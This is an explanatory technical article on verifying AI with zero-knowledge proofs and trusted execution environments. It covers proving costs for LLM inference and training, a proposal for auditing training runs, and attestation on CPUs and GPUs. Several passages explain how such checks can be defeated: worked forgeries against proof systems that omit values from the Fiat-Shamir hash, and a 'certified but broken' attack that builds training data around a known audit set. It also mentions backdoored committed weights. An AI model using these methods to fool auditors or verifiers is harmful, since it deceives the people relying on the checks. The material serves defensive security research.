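*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes much of the overhead to arithmetic. AI chips are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication has to be split into many smaller ones. Until very recently, proof software also did not use the parts of a GPU designed for neural networks.

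Proving also takes a lot of memory. When a GPU runs a model normally, it can discard most intermediate values once the next layer has used them. The prover has to commit to all of them and often reload them later to answer a check. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values, too many to fit in either the GPU's memory or the host computer's.

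Some of the work of proving doesn't depend on the length of the text. In a fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues measured, the work of opening the commitments to fixed weights hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. Longer texts therefore take less work per token to prove, until attention dominates, because its computation grows with the square of the length.

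### Small models on ordinary processors

ZKML is a compiler that converts existing models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. It took about an hour to prove one run of a GPT-2 version with 81 million weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* reports a proving time of 1.5 seconds per GPT-2 token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier.

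Gailly and colleagues report higher speeds for DeepProve, which proves complete replies at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the version of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. When several machines share the proving, the rate rises to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Proofs take much longer per token for short texts. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports tests of DeepProve's proof software on 32 processor threads, in which a proof for 16 tokens of GPT-2 took 104 seconds, or 6.5 seconds per token. Different hardware may explain part of the gap, but text length clearly matters, because going from 4 tokens to 32 made the proof take only 1.8 times as long, so the time per token fell by more than three quarters.

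### Large models on a single GPU

In 2024, zkLLM produced the first proof for a language model much larger than GPT-2. It proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one processor core. It also reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced proofs for Google's Gemma 4 at 53 tokens a second. Attestable calls these alpha results and limits texts to 16,000 tokens for now. FlashProve and Sable followed in November.

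The developers of each system reported the figures below, on different hardware and for texts of different lengths.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | one A100 GPU | 2.6 | under 200 kB | 1–3 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | CPU server | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | CPU server | 1.4 | – | 1–3.7 s |
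| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | one H100 GPU | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | one H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 111 | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network. About 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for any one token, and the prover's work grows with the active weights (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Multiplying active weights by tokens per second therefore gives a fairer comparison: about 1.4 trillion for Sable, 1.6 trillion for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve, against 33 billion for zkLLM. Newer GPUs account for some of the improvement over zkLLM. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really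 answered you* that the only earlier proof of the Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

FlashProve reaches 111 tokens a second only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. It proves a single request at about 17 tokens a second, so a customer would wait about a minute for the proof of a full 1,024-token request, though the reply can arrive earlier. The prover loads the weights into the GPU in pieces, so one 80 GB card is enough, but the computer also needs about 290 GB of RAM.

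The speeds also depend on what each proof covers. FlashProve's rate counts every token in the request, including the prompt, but its default proof checks only one output token, so each checked token takes about nine seconds of GPU time. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge and is about seven times larger than FlashProve's.

Comparisons with plain inference have a similar problem. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, but the baseline is Solberg's own software for running the integer version of the model. If that software is slower than vLLM, the factor understates Sable's overhead.

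Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. A clinic that buys a few diagnoses a day could easily pay that. A company that answers millions of questions would multiply its costs if it proved every reply, but it could prove a small share. If customers received their replies and then chose one in a hundred to be proved, FlashProve's proofs would nearly double the company's GPU bill.

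### Proofs of single layers and operations

Some systems split the proof into pieces. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a transformer separately and links the layers with hashes. For example, the hash of layer 5's output must match the hash of layer 6's input, so the provider can't replace the values passed between them. Many machines can prove different layers at the same time. The individual proofs take 3.5 to 3.7 KB, and a 12-layer model needs about 83 KB in total, compared with 101 to 126 KB for the single proofs of earlier systems.

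A verifier with little time can choose to check only the layers that affect the output most, and NanoZK includes a method for selecting them. The provider could still cheat in any layer that the verifier skips. Full soundness requires checking every layer, so the relevant proof size for a whole model is 83 KB, not 3.5 KB.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further, into reusable proofs for individual operations that a developer can combine for different architectures. Speeds measured on such parts don't directly apply to complete models. Song, for instance, reports a verification time of 10.1 milliseconds, but the test used a small, 64-row reference circuit rather than a language model.

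### Why training is harder to prove

A training step starts with the same forward pass as inference. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which takes two more matrix products for every product of data and weights in the forward pass. Finally, the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses square roots and divisions in each update. A complete proof has to cover all of this and show that the averages were carried over correctly from one step to the next.

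Training also requires repeated commitments. An inference provider commits to its weights once, which takes about 39 minutes with FlashProve, and reuses that commitment for millions of requests. In ordinary training, every weight changes at every step, so each step needs a new commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing trained models, gives a commitment time of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion weights.

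If each training step took 250 seconds to prove, one prover would need more than nine months for a run of 100,000 steps. Several provers could work on different steps at once if the trainer had saved the weights at each step, but this would not reduce the total computation.

### Proofs of training so far

The first proofs of full training covered small image models. zkDL combines the work of all layers into one flat circuit, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe it as suited to networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million weights. It merges the proof of each step with the proof of all earlier steps, so the final proof does not grow with the number of steps.

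For language models, the work has concentrated on fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task through further training. VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. This avoids the repeated commitments, because most of the model never changes. Xia and colleagues list proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one 80 GB A100 GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the frozen weights takes another 156 to 554 seconds.

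Memory limits model size. A proof of one LoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, but fits on an 80 GB card because the prover handles one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues found that a 13-billion-weight configuration was too large for a 40 GB GPU. They also list a newer system, VFT, which takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the steps of a whole run into one certificate. Its developers don't report the model's size, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement over VeriLoRA comes from a better method.

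A proof can also cover a single property of the training. VeriDP proves that the trainer capped each record's contribution to the gradient and added random noise. Differentially private training uses these two steps to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. The proof takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights. At 8.5 seconds per record, proving one pass over a hospital's 5,000 X-rays would take about 12 hours.

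zkLLMPoT checks the finished model instead. An auditor picks test inputs, and the trainer proves that the committed weights reach the claimed score on them. The cost does not depend on how many steps the training took. For a 512-token test, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover most of the model's operations rather than all of them, and they exclude the commitment. Such a proof shows how well the model performs on the auditor's inputs, but not which data or procedure produced it.

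### A proposal for whole training runs

Laws and treaties may need evidence about the procedure. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ operations, but regulators rely on companies to report the number themselves. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check such claims for the largest models. Their design proves only a sample of the work, and it forces the trainer to commit to everything before learning which parts the auditor will choose. It works like this:

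1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure $s$, the dataset $D$ and the starting weights $w_0$:

$$h = H\big(H(s)\,\|\,R(D)\,\|\,R(w_0)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree, and $\|$ joins the values. The procedure stays secret, including the model's architecture.

2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the procedure.

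3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the results as a chain of hashes. The trainer also stores recent weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, 100 steps take up 81 TB.

4. A device on the network connections between the computers hashes the data that passes through. Without this independent record, the trainer could invent a run and publish hashes that were consistent with one another.

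5. Once the published chain is frozen, the auditor chooses a step and some random entries from its intermediate values. The trainer repeats that part of the step and proves that the entries match the published hashes and follow from the committed procedure.

The network device can be a passive tap that the auditor owns or a network card that attests to its own software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the card easier to install but weaker against an attacker who can tamper with its firmware or supply chain. Neither captures traffic between GPUs in the same computer.

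The proofs would cover the floating-point numbers that the GPUs computed, rather than an integer version of the model. They would run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, with special circuits for floating-point operations. Each circuit splits a number into its sign, exponent and digits and uses integer arithmetic to check that the GPU rounded correctly. Rounding breaks the exact equations that Freivalds' check and sumcheck rely on, so the proof instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of most matrix products.

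For a 100,000-step run with a budget of $100 million, the proposal's suggested mixture of checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget. This includes 10,000 proofs of single operations for about $120,000, ten proofs of complete steps for about $140,000, and some checks of intermediate size. An auditor checking only whether the trainer had exceeded a limit on computation might need to spend just $15,000 to $25,000, because a larger model, extra data or extra steps would leave fairly obvious mismatches in the hashes or the network record.

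### How much of the proposal rests on measurements

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the trainer's costs. An earlier estimate, which they cite, put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. That estimate is for proving the whole computation, as existing zkML systems do, while in the new design the trainer proves only a tiny part of it.

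The proposal reduces proving costs by sampling both the training steps and the matrix entries checked within each step. At its prices, a proof of one complete step costs about $14,000, while an average step in the $100 million run costs $1,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would therefore cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget, and would still check only a sample of the entries in each matrix product. Checking every entry of one of the larger products in a single layer would need about twice as many constraints as the sampled proof of a complete step, which covers all 126 layers.

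The largest part of the 2 to 10% overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable, which the trainer needs to reproduce the committed values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. They then applied this range to a 405-billion-weight model. The test used one way of dividing a model among GPUs, but large runs usually combine several. For tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix products between GPUs, the best repeatable setting they found reduced communication speed by 64%. They think the effect on total time might be small, but say it could reach 6 to 10% unless someone writes a faster routine.

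The rest of the estimate is less certain. It allows 0.5 to 1.5% for hashing during training, which assumes an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6 to 3.3%. The figures for proving assume that each GPU can handle a million constraints per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. These figures also assume about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, but the real number could be from 50 to 150.

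They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. That schedule depends on progress on thirteen open problems. The base design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after the main training, or training spread over several data centres. They consider the backward pass the greatest risk, because nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in native floating point. Their first target is a transformer with only a million weights, and if that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

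## When a valid proof misleads

A proof can pass every check and still mislead the clinic. A bug in the proof software or a failure in the cryptography may let a false statement pass. Or the statement may be true but mean less than the clinic assumes.

### Values missing from the hash

In a Fiat-Shamir proof, the prover gets the verifier's random questions by hashing everything it has fixed so far. *Unfaithful Claims*, a March 2026 report from the security firm OtterSec, describes six proof systems that left something out of the hash. In all six, a forger could get the verifier to accept an impossible statement, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. zkML tools build on two of the six, Jolt and Expander.

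A small example shows how the forgery works. Suppose the X-ray model returns two scores out of 100, $v_0 = 20$ for "healthy" and $v_1 = 80$ for "pneumonia". The verifier tests them through their multilinear extension at a random point $r$:

$$(1-r)\,v_0 + r\,v_1 = c$$

$c$ is the value that the rest of the proof leads to. With $r = 4$ and arithmetic modulo 101, $c$ is $-60 + 320 = 260$, or 58. If the hash that produced $r$ covered the scores, changing them would change $r$, and the false scores would almost certainly fail. If the hash left them out, $r$ stays at 4 whatever scores the prover reports, so the prover can choose 10 for pneumonia and solve $-3v_0 + 40 = 58$, which gives $v_0 = -6$, or 95. The clinic receives a valid proof that a scan with clear signs of pneumonia scored 95 for healthy.

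Expander, Binius64 and Cairo-M left out public inputs or outputs, as in this example. Jolt, Nexus and Ceno left out intermediate claims that the proof itself carries. To save space, Jolt's prover omits one coefficient of each sumcheck polynomial, and the verifier works it out from the previous claim. In the earlier sumcheck example, the prover would send only the 70 and the 2 from $70 + 24x + 2x^2$. The verifier would then compute the polynomial's value at $\rho = 4$ as $4v - 466$, where $v$ is the claimed sum. A prover that can choose $v$ after learning $\rho$ can reach any value it needs.

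Some of the other forgeries take more algebra. Ceno's requires solving a quadratic equation, and in Cairo-M the unknown values appear in the denominators of fractions.

| System | Left out of the hash | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | starting claims of sumchecks | September 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
| Nexus | totals of lookup checks | October 2025 | October 24, 2025 |
| Cairo-M | public inputs, outputs and machine state | October 2025 | October 31, 2025 |
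| Expander | public inputs | November 2025 | January 21, 2026 |
| Ceno | results of memory and lookup checks | November 2025 | March 5, 2026 |
| Binius64 | public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | December 29, 2025 |

Each repair took only a line or two of code. Ordinary tests had missed the bugs because they run an honest prover, whose proofs pass with or without the bug. Tests that change values at random rarely find the bugs either, because a random change has almost no chance of satisfying the equation, which a forger would solve rather than guess at. OtterSec also blames academic papers, which usually describe a live exchange between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In software with many layers, programmers working on one layer may assume that another layer does the hashing.

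One safeguard is to hash every value automatically as the prover writes it into the proof. This would not cover public inputs, which reach the verifier separately, and Binius64 had the bug despite using this kind of design. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft internet specification, sets out a general procedure so that teams need not invent their own.

Soundness bugs can also arise outside the hash. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a later flaw in which Jolt's verifier accepted the prover's value for a polynomial at the random point without checking that it matched the polynomial the prover had sent. A forger could therefore join two proof fragments that were each consistent but did not belong together. Jolt's developers have fixed this bug too.

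A circuit, the list of equations that a proof must satisfy, can also have too few equations. To prove that 22 divided by 7 is 3 with remainder 1, a circuit should check that $22 = 7 \cdot 3 + 1$ and that the remainder is below 7. If the programmer forgets the second check, a prover can prove a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 8. EZKL's *Security*, a documentation page for a compiler that turns neural networks into circuits, warns of such underconstrained circuits. EZKL's developers expect a compiler to make fewer of these mistakes than people who write circuits by hand, but they say that nobody has audited their software and that they don't guarantee its security.

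### An attack on Fiat-Shamir itself

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found an attack that works even when the hash covers everything it should. They made the verifier accept proofs of false statements in a Fiat-Shamir version of GKR, which chains sumchecks from layer to layer.

*How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, explains the idea with an imaginary proof system in which a prover can cheat only if the verifier's random challenge happens to equal the program's true output. This practically never happens in a live conversation. With Fiat-Shamir, the prover can calculate the challenge in advance, but editing the program or its inputs to produce that number changes the hash, and therefore the challenge.

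The forger can get around this by writing a program that calculates the challenge itself. The program contains a copy of the hash function and receives the same data that the proof system will hash: a fingerprint of the program, the false output and the secret input, from which the program can compute the commitment. The program's true output is then the challenge, which lets the forger "prove" the false output without having known the challenge when writing the program.

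*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a research forum post, lists conditions for the real attack. The proof system must accept general-purpose programs, and the secret input must have room for a commitment or hash value. GKR also helps the attacker because its prover does not commit to the intermediate steps of the computation.

Sources disagree on how far this threatens practical systems. *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, on the same blog, treats the attack as real but very contrived. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* on Schneier on Security, calls the paper exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. The forum post leaves open how severe the problem is for other systems. The danger to the clinic seems small because the hospitals fixed both the architecture and the weights, and an X-ray classifier does not compute the proof system's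 hash function. The danger is greater for a service that proves any program its customers submit.

### The assumptions behind soundness

The random-oracle model behind Fiat-Shamir is an idealisation, since no real hash function gives truly random answers. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) look for a version of the transform that would be secure with a real hash function.

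Commitments need assumptions of their own. A Merkle tree, which Sable uses, is binding only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. zkLLM and zkGPT use commitments built on elliptic curves, which are binding only if it is hard to find $k$ given two points $G$ and $H = kG$ on the curve (the discrete logarithm problem). A simple commitment to a weight $w$ is $wG + sH$, where $s$ is a random number. Anyone who knew $k$ could open it to a different weight $w'$ by replacing $s$ with $s + (w - w')/k$. A large quantum computer could find $k$, but hash-based commitments would not fail in this way.

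Many hash-based systems also use FRI, a test that committed data lie close to a low-degree polynomial. Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs Part 1* describes two gaps in the usual reasoning about it. At looser settings, several polynomials can be close enough to the data, so FRI does not bind the prover to one of them, as a polynomial commitment should. Fiat-Shamir can also undo some of the benefit of repeating a protocol in parallel to reduce its error, because a forger can retry each round separately, beating some repetitions in one round and the rest in the next.

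### What a true statement leaves out

If the software is correct and all the assumptions hold, the stranger's proof establishes that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this answer. The clinic may still conclude more than this from the proof.

One reason is the conversion from floating-point numbers to integers. If the hospitals measured the accuracy of the original model, their figure does not automatically apply to the integer model in the proof. An X-ray that scores 0.503 in one version could score 0.498 in the other, which would put it on the other side of a 0.5 threshold. The hospitals can avoid the problem by testing the integer model before they commit to it. Attestable, the start-up with proofs for Gemma 4, calls its integer arithmetic a temporary limitation, according to noze.

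A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the weights are any good. The stranger could commit to random numbers, or to a model with a backdoor, and still produce a valid proof for every answer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose proofs that a model with fixed private weights reaches a stated score for accuracy or fairness. A customer could then check that the model behind an answer is the one that achieved the score. How informative the score is depends on how the test was run, which is a serious problem.

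A valid proof can also mislead because of its input. When the clinic sends its own X-ray, it knows what $x$ is, but an insurer that accepts a hospital's proof about a hidden scan doesn't know whether the scan belongs to the right patient or has been altered. The alterations can be small, because anyone with the weights can use the gradient to search for changes that push the answer in a chosen direction. EZKL's developers therefore warn that a neural network is not an adequate hash function, since its output doesn't establish which input produced it. The X-ray machine could sign each image, and the proof could include a check of the signature. The insurer would then have to trust the machine and whoever holds its signing key.

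The same issue arises with whole datasets. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes proofs that a model will perform well on new data, assumes that the dataset is authenticated and that the prover can't invent or modify it. It leaves enforcement to outside authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, but that statement includes the answer $y$, which can itself reveal secrets. If a model only calculates $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a customer can send the input $(1, 0)$ to learn $w_1$ and $(0, 1)$ to learn $w_2$. The weights of larger networks are harder to recover, but a customer who collects enough answers can train a copy on them. Models also tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an attacker who has a patient's X-ray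 may be able to guess whether it was in the hospitals' data. EZKL's developers consider these membership inference attacks especially dangerous when the proof is meant to keep a model and its training data private. A provider could round its answers to reveal less, but it would have to include the rounding in the computation it proves.

### A certified model that fails on new patients

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how little a proved test score can mean. They consider an auditor who wants to check a company's model without seeing its weights. The auditor sends a test set, and the company commits to its model and training data, then proves in zero knowledge that the model scores well on the test. Later, customers receive proofs that their answers come from the certified model.

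The weak point is that the company sees the test set before it commits. Suppose an insurer wants to deny nearly all claims but needs a certificate of accuracy. It can construct its training data like this:

1. It takes every case in the auditor's test set, with the correct decision.
2. For each case and each numerical feature, such as age, it adds two near copies. One has the feature slightly higher, by $\varepsilon$, and the other has it lower by the same amount. The insurer labels both "deny".
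3. It trains a decision tree on this data with a standard algorithm, until every branch ends in cases with the same label.

With 1,000 test cases and 10 features, step 2 adds 20,000 near copies. A decision tree divides the space of possible cases into boxes and gives one decision for each box. The box around an approved test case cannot include any near copy labelled "deny", so it must end within $\varepsilon$ of the test case in every direction. The tree therefore classifies every test case correctly but denies everyone who isn't almost identical to an approved test case.

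Luck and colleagues tried variants of this attack on six public datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. They usually gave the attacker 1,000 test cases and set aside 30% of the data to measure performance on new cases. In the most extreme variant, the attacker gave the near copies and the rest of the training data the wrong labels, instead of always using "deny". One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions.

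The insurer's version looked less extreme. It used employment data, with one outcome standing in for denial. On the audit data, accuracy was close to 100% and the denial rate looked normal. On new cases, the denial rate approached 100%, but accuracy fell only to about 60% because about 60% of cases actually belonged in the denial category.

A proof of correct training would not catch this, because the company trains exactly as agreed, but on data it designed to mislead the auditor. Comparing the training data with the test data doesn't reliably catch it either. Luck and colleagues proved that an attacker can add copies of the test cases until the two datasets pass Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of averages.

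The evidence is strongest for decision trees, which can memorise isolated points exactly. The attack was weaker against neural networks. On the employment data, the attacked networks averaged 88.82% on the audit data and 69.83% on new data. The gap is still misleading, but an auditor who required 95% would have rejected the average network.

The same approach defeats a fairness audit. The attacker labels the audit cases at random, so that men and women get similar results on them. The attacker then labels the surrounding cases by sex. The resulting models had almost no gap between the sexes on the audit data but a gap close to the maximum on new data.

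The company can also make a valid proof of differentially private training misleading by duplicating records, which doesn't require the test set. If it includes a patient's record ten times, that patient can have up to ten times the influence that the noise added during training can hide, but the proof that the company followed the procedure remains valid. VeriDP also limits influence per record, so it seems open to the same attack unless something else rules out duplicates.

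### Committing before the test

The mistake resembles the missing hash inputs in Jolt and Expander, because in each case the prover learns the question before it has to fix its answer. Ordinary soundness covers only the exact statement being proved. Here, that statement is that model $h$ passes the test on one dataset, written $f(h, S_{\text{audit}}) = 1$. The auditor wants to know whether the model would also pass on other samples from the same population $\mathcal{D}$.

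Luck and colleagues therefore propose a definition of soundness that refers to the population. If a committed model lacks the desired property there, by more than a stated margin, the auditor must reject it with high probability, however the company cheats. The margin is necessary because any finite test can be slightly off. Their protocol meets the definition by changing the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
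2. The auditor draws $n$ new cases at random from the population and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge how the committed model performs on them.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and accepts a measured rate of up to $t + \delta$. The probability of accepting a model whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$ is then at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

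With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.02$, this is about 0.07%. If the target is 5%, a model passes if its measured error rate is at most 7%, and the auditor can be confident that its true error rate is at most 9%. Halving $\delta$ requires four times as many cases for the same confidence. The formula holds only if the cases are independent of the model, which is why the commitment has to come first.

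Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published audit schemes and judged three vulnerable and three conditionally vulnerable. The conditionally vulnerable schemes lack detail about the audit procedure but allow public test sets, which a company could have studied in advance. The other three resist the attack, including one from 2022 in which the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test data. Most of the vulnerable schemes need a different procedure rather than new cryptography, and in several of them the existing proof fits directly into step 3. The order also matters for zkLLMPoT, because an auditor can use its scores to learn about new inputs only if the trainer committed before seeing the test.

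With the new order, the company sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the company's next model. The hospitals might have to find and label thousands of new X-rays for every version. Auditors could instead use additional cryptography to hide the cases, or keep checking the model on customers' queries after release. The guarantee also applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so a test on adults' X-rays would be weak evidence of how well the model works at a children's clinic.

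The company may also worry that the auditor will choose unusually hard cases. *AudiFair*, by Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, addresses this in fairness audits by using a joint coin toss to help generate the test data, so that neither side can manipulate the data. With 10,000 test cases and a model made of 100 small decision trees, generating the proof takes 42 seconds and checking it takes 2.

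Proofs of private training remain harder to repair because the company has to supply the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the company could prove that no signer appears twice. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop more general forgeries.

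## How trusted execution environments isolate and attest AI workloads

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the clinic's X-ray even from the stranger who runs the model. It slows a language model by roughly 1 to 40%, depending largely on how well the software suits the TEE.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

An ordinary operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. Cloud servers add a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine. With a TEE, the hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but can't read or change the contents of that memory.

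Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process, called an enclave. The operating system stays outside the enclave, so code inside can't use disks or the network directly. Guo and colleagues note that writing applications for this takes significant effort. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so existing applications can run unchanged, but the user has to trust a complete operating system as well as the application. Large AI models usually run in these confidential virtual machines because NVIDIA's protected GPU mode requires one.

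### Keeping the operator out of memory

The processor encrypts a virtual machine's data before writing it to main memory, using a key that is unique to that virtual machine and inaccessible to the hypervisor.

Encryption alone would not stop tampering. A hypervisor could copy an encrypted page of memory and put it back later, so that a program would find old model weights where it had stored new ones. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's design, explains how SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each 4 KB page and at which address that machine expects it. The processor checks the table when software tries to use a page, and it blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a virtual machine.

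*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how TDX instead marks each small block of protected memory with a bit. A write from outside clears the bit. When the virtual machine next reads that block, the processor detects the change, and Intel's management software shuts the virtual machine down. Reads from outside return only zeros. An optional authentication code also detects changes made directly to the memory chips, but TDX does not defend against a physical attacker who restores old contents.

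The virtual machine still needs some unprotected pages to exchange data with disks and network cards. It has to encrypt any private data before writing it to those pages.

### Measuring the code

Isolation would not help the clinic if the protected program sent the stranger a copy of every X-ray. The hardware therefore measures the code by computing a cryptographic hash of it as it loads. In TDX, the hypervisor supplies the first memory pages, and Intel's software hashes their addresses and contents into a register. Changing one byte changes the hash. Once the hypervisor declares the set of pages complete, nobody can alter that register.

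Those first pages contain only firmware, the code that starts the operating system. Four more registers are available for later components. Software can extend one of them with a new value $x$, but it can't overwrite it:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA384}(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, x)$$

SHA384 is a hash function, and $\|$ joins the two values. The firmware records the core of the operating system before starting it. If the stranger has tampered with that core, the running core could extend the register again, but it could not feasibly find an $x$ that restores the expected value.

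Each component has to measure the next, and Guo and colleagues warn that this is difficult to do for a whole operating system and its applications. Confidential containers avoid much of this difficulty. The hardware measures a policy that lists the hashes of the permitted application packages, and the attested software runs only those packages.

### The signed report

The clinic needs to receive the measurement in a form that the stranger can't forge. Simplified, an attestation report consists of four values and a signature over them:

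$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(m \,\|\, v \,\|\, n \,\|\, u\big)$$

Here $k$ is a signing key that the operator can't read. Each value prevents a different kind of cheating:

- The measurement $m$ prevents the stranger from loading a different program.
- The firmware versions and security settings $v$ prevent him from running old firmware with known flaws or switching protections off.
- The nonce $n$, a random number that the clinic has just chosen, prevents him from reusing last month's report.
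- The user data $u$ usually contain the hash of a public key that the program created inside the TEE. Without it, the stranger could obtain a genuine report from a protected machine while the clinic's encrypted connection ended at an unprotected one. With it, the clinic can encrypt the X-ray so that only the attested program can read it.

AMD and Intel both provide a single 64-byte field for $n$ and $u$, so programs often fill it with hashes that cover both.

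The clinic also needs to know that $k$ belongs to a real chip. AMD derives each processor's signing key from a secret built into the chip and from the current firmware versions, so old firmware can't sign as if it were new. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate AMD key, which certifies the processor's key.

Intel's chain has an extra stage. The processor first protects the report with a secret code that only the same machine can check. An SGX enclave checks the code and signs the report with its own attestation key. A second enclave certifies that key with a platform key, for which Intel has issued a certificate. TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX as well.

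To verify the report, the clinic follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and checks that none has been revoked. It then verifies the nonce and the firmware versions and compares $m$ with the value it expects. That value has to come from someone the clinic trusts, just as the commitment to the weights had to come from the hospitals. If the hospitals publish the program and a way to rebuild it exactly, anyone can recompute $m$.

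The hospitals can also use attestation to protect the model. They can give the stranger encrypted weights and run a server that releases the decryption key only to a virtual machine with a satisfactory report. He could then sell the model's answers without being able to copy its weights.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

A GPU has its own processor and memory, which the CPU's protections don't cover. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined how NVIDIA adds such protections to the H100, a data-centre GPU. Much of the design is secret, so they pieced it together from patents, open driver code and experiments.

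When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. A firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers from the host, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do.

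The GPU has its own attestation report, signed with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. Software in the virtual machine compares up to 64 of the report's measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. Encrypted data then travel through an unprotected buffer to the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected memory. Counters in the encryption make the GPU reject old messages.

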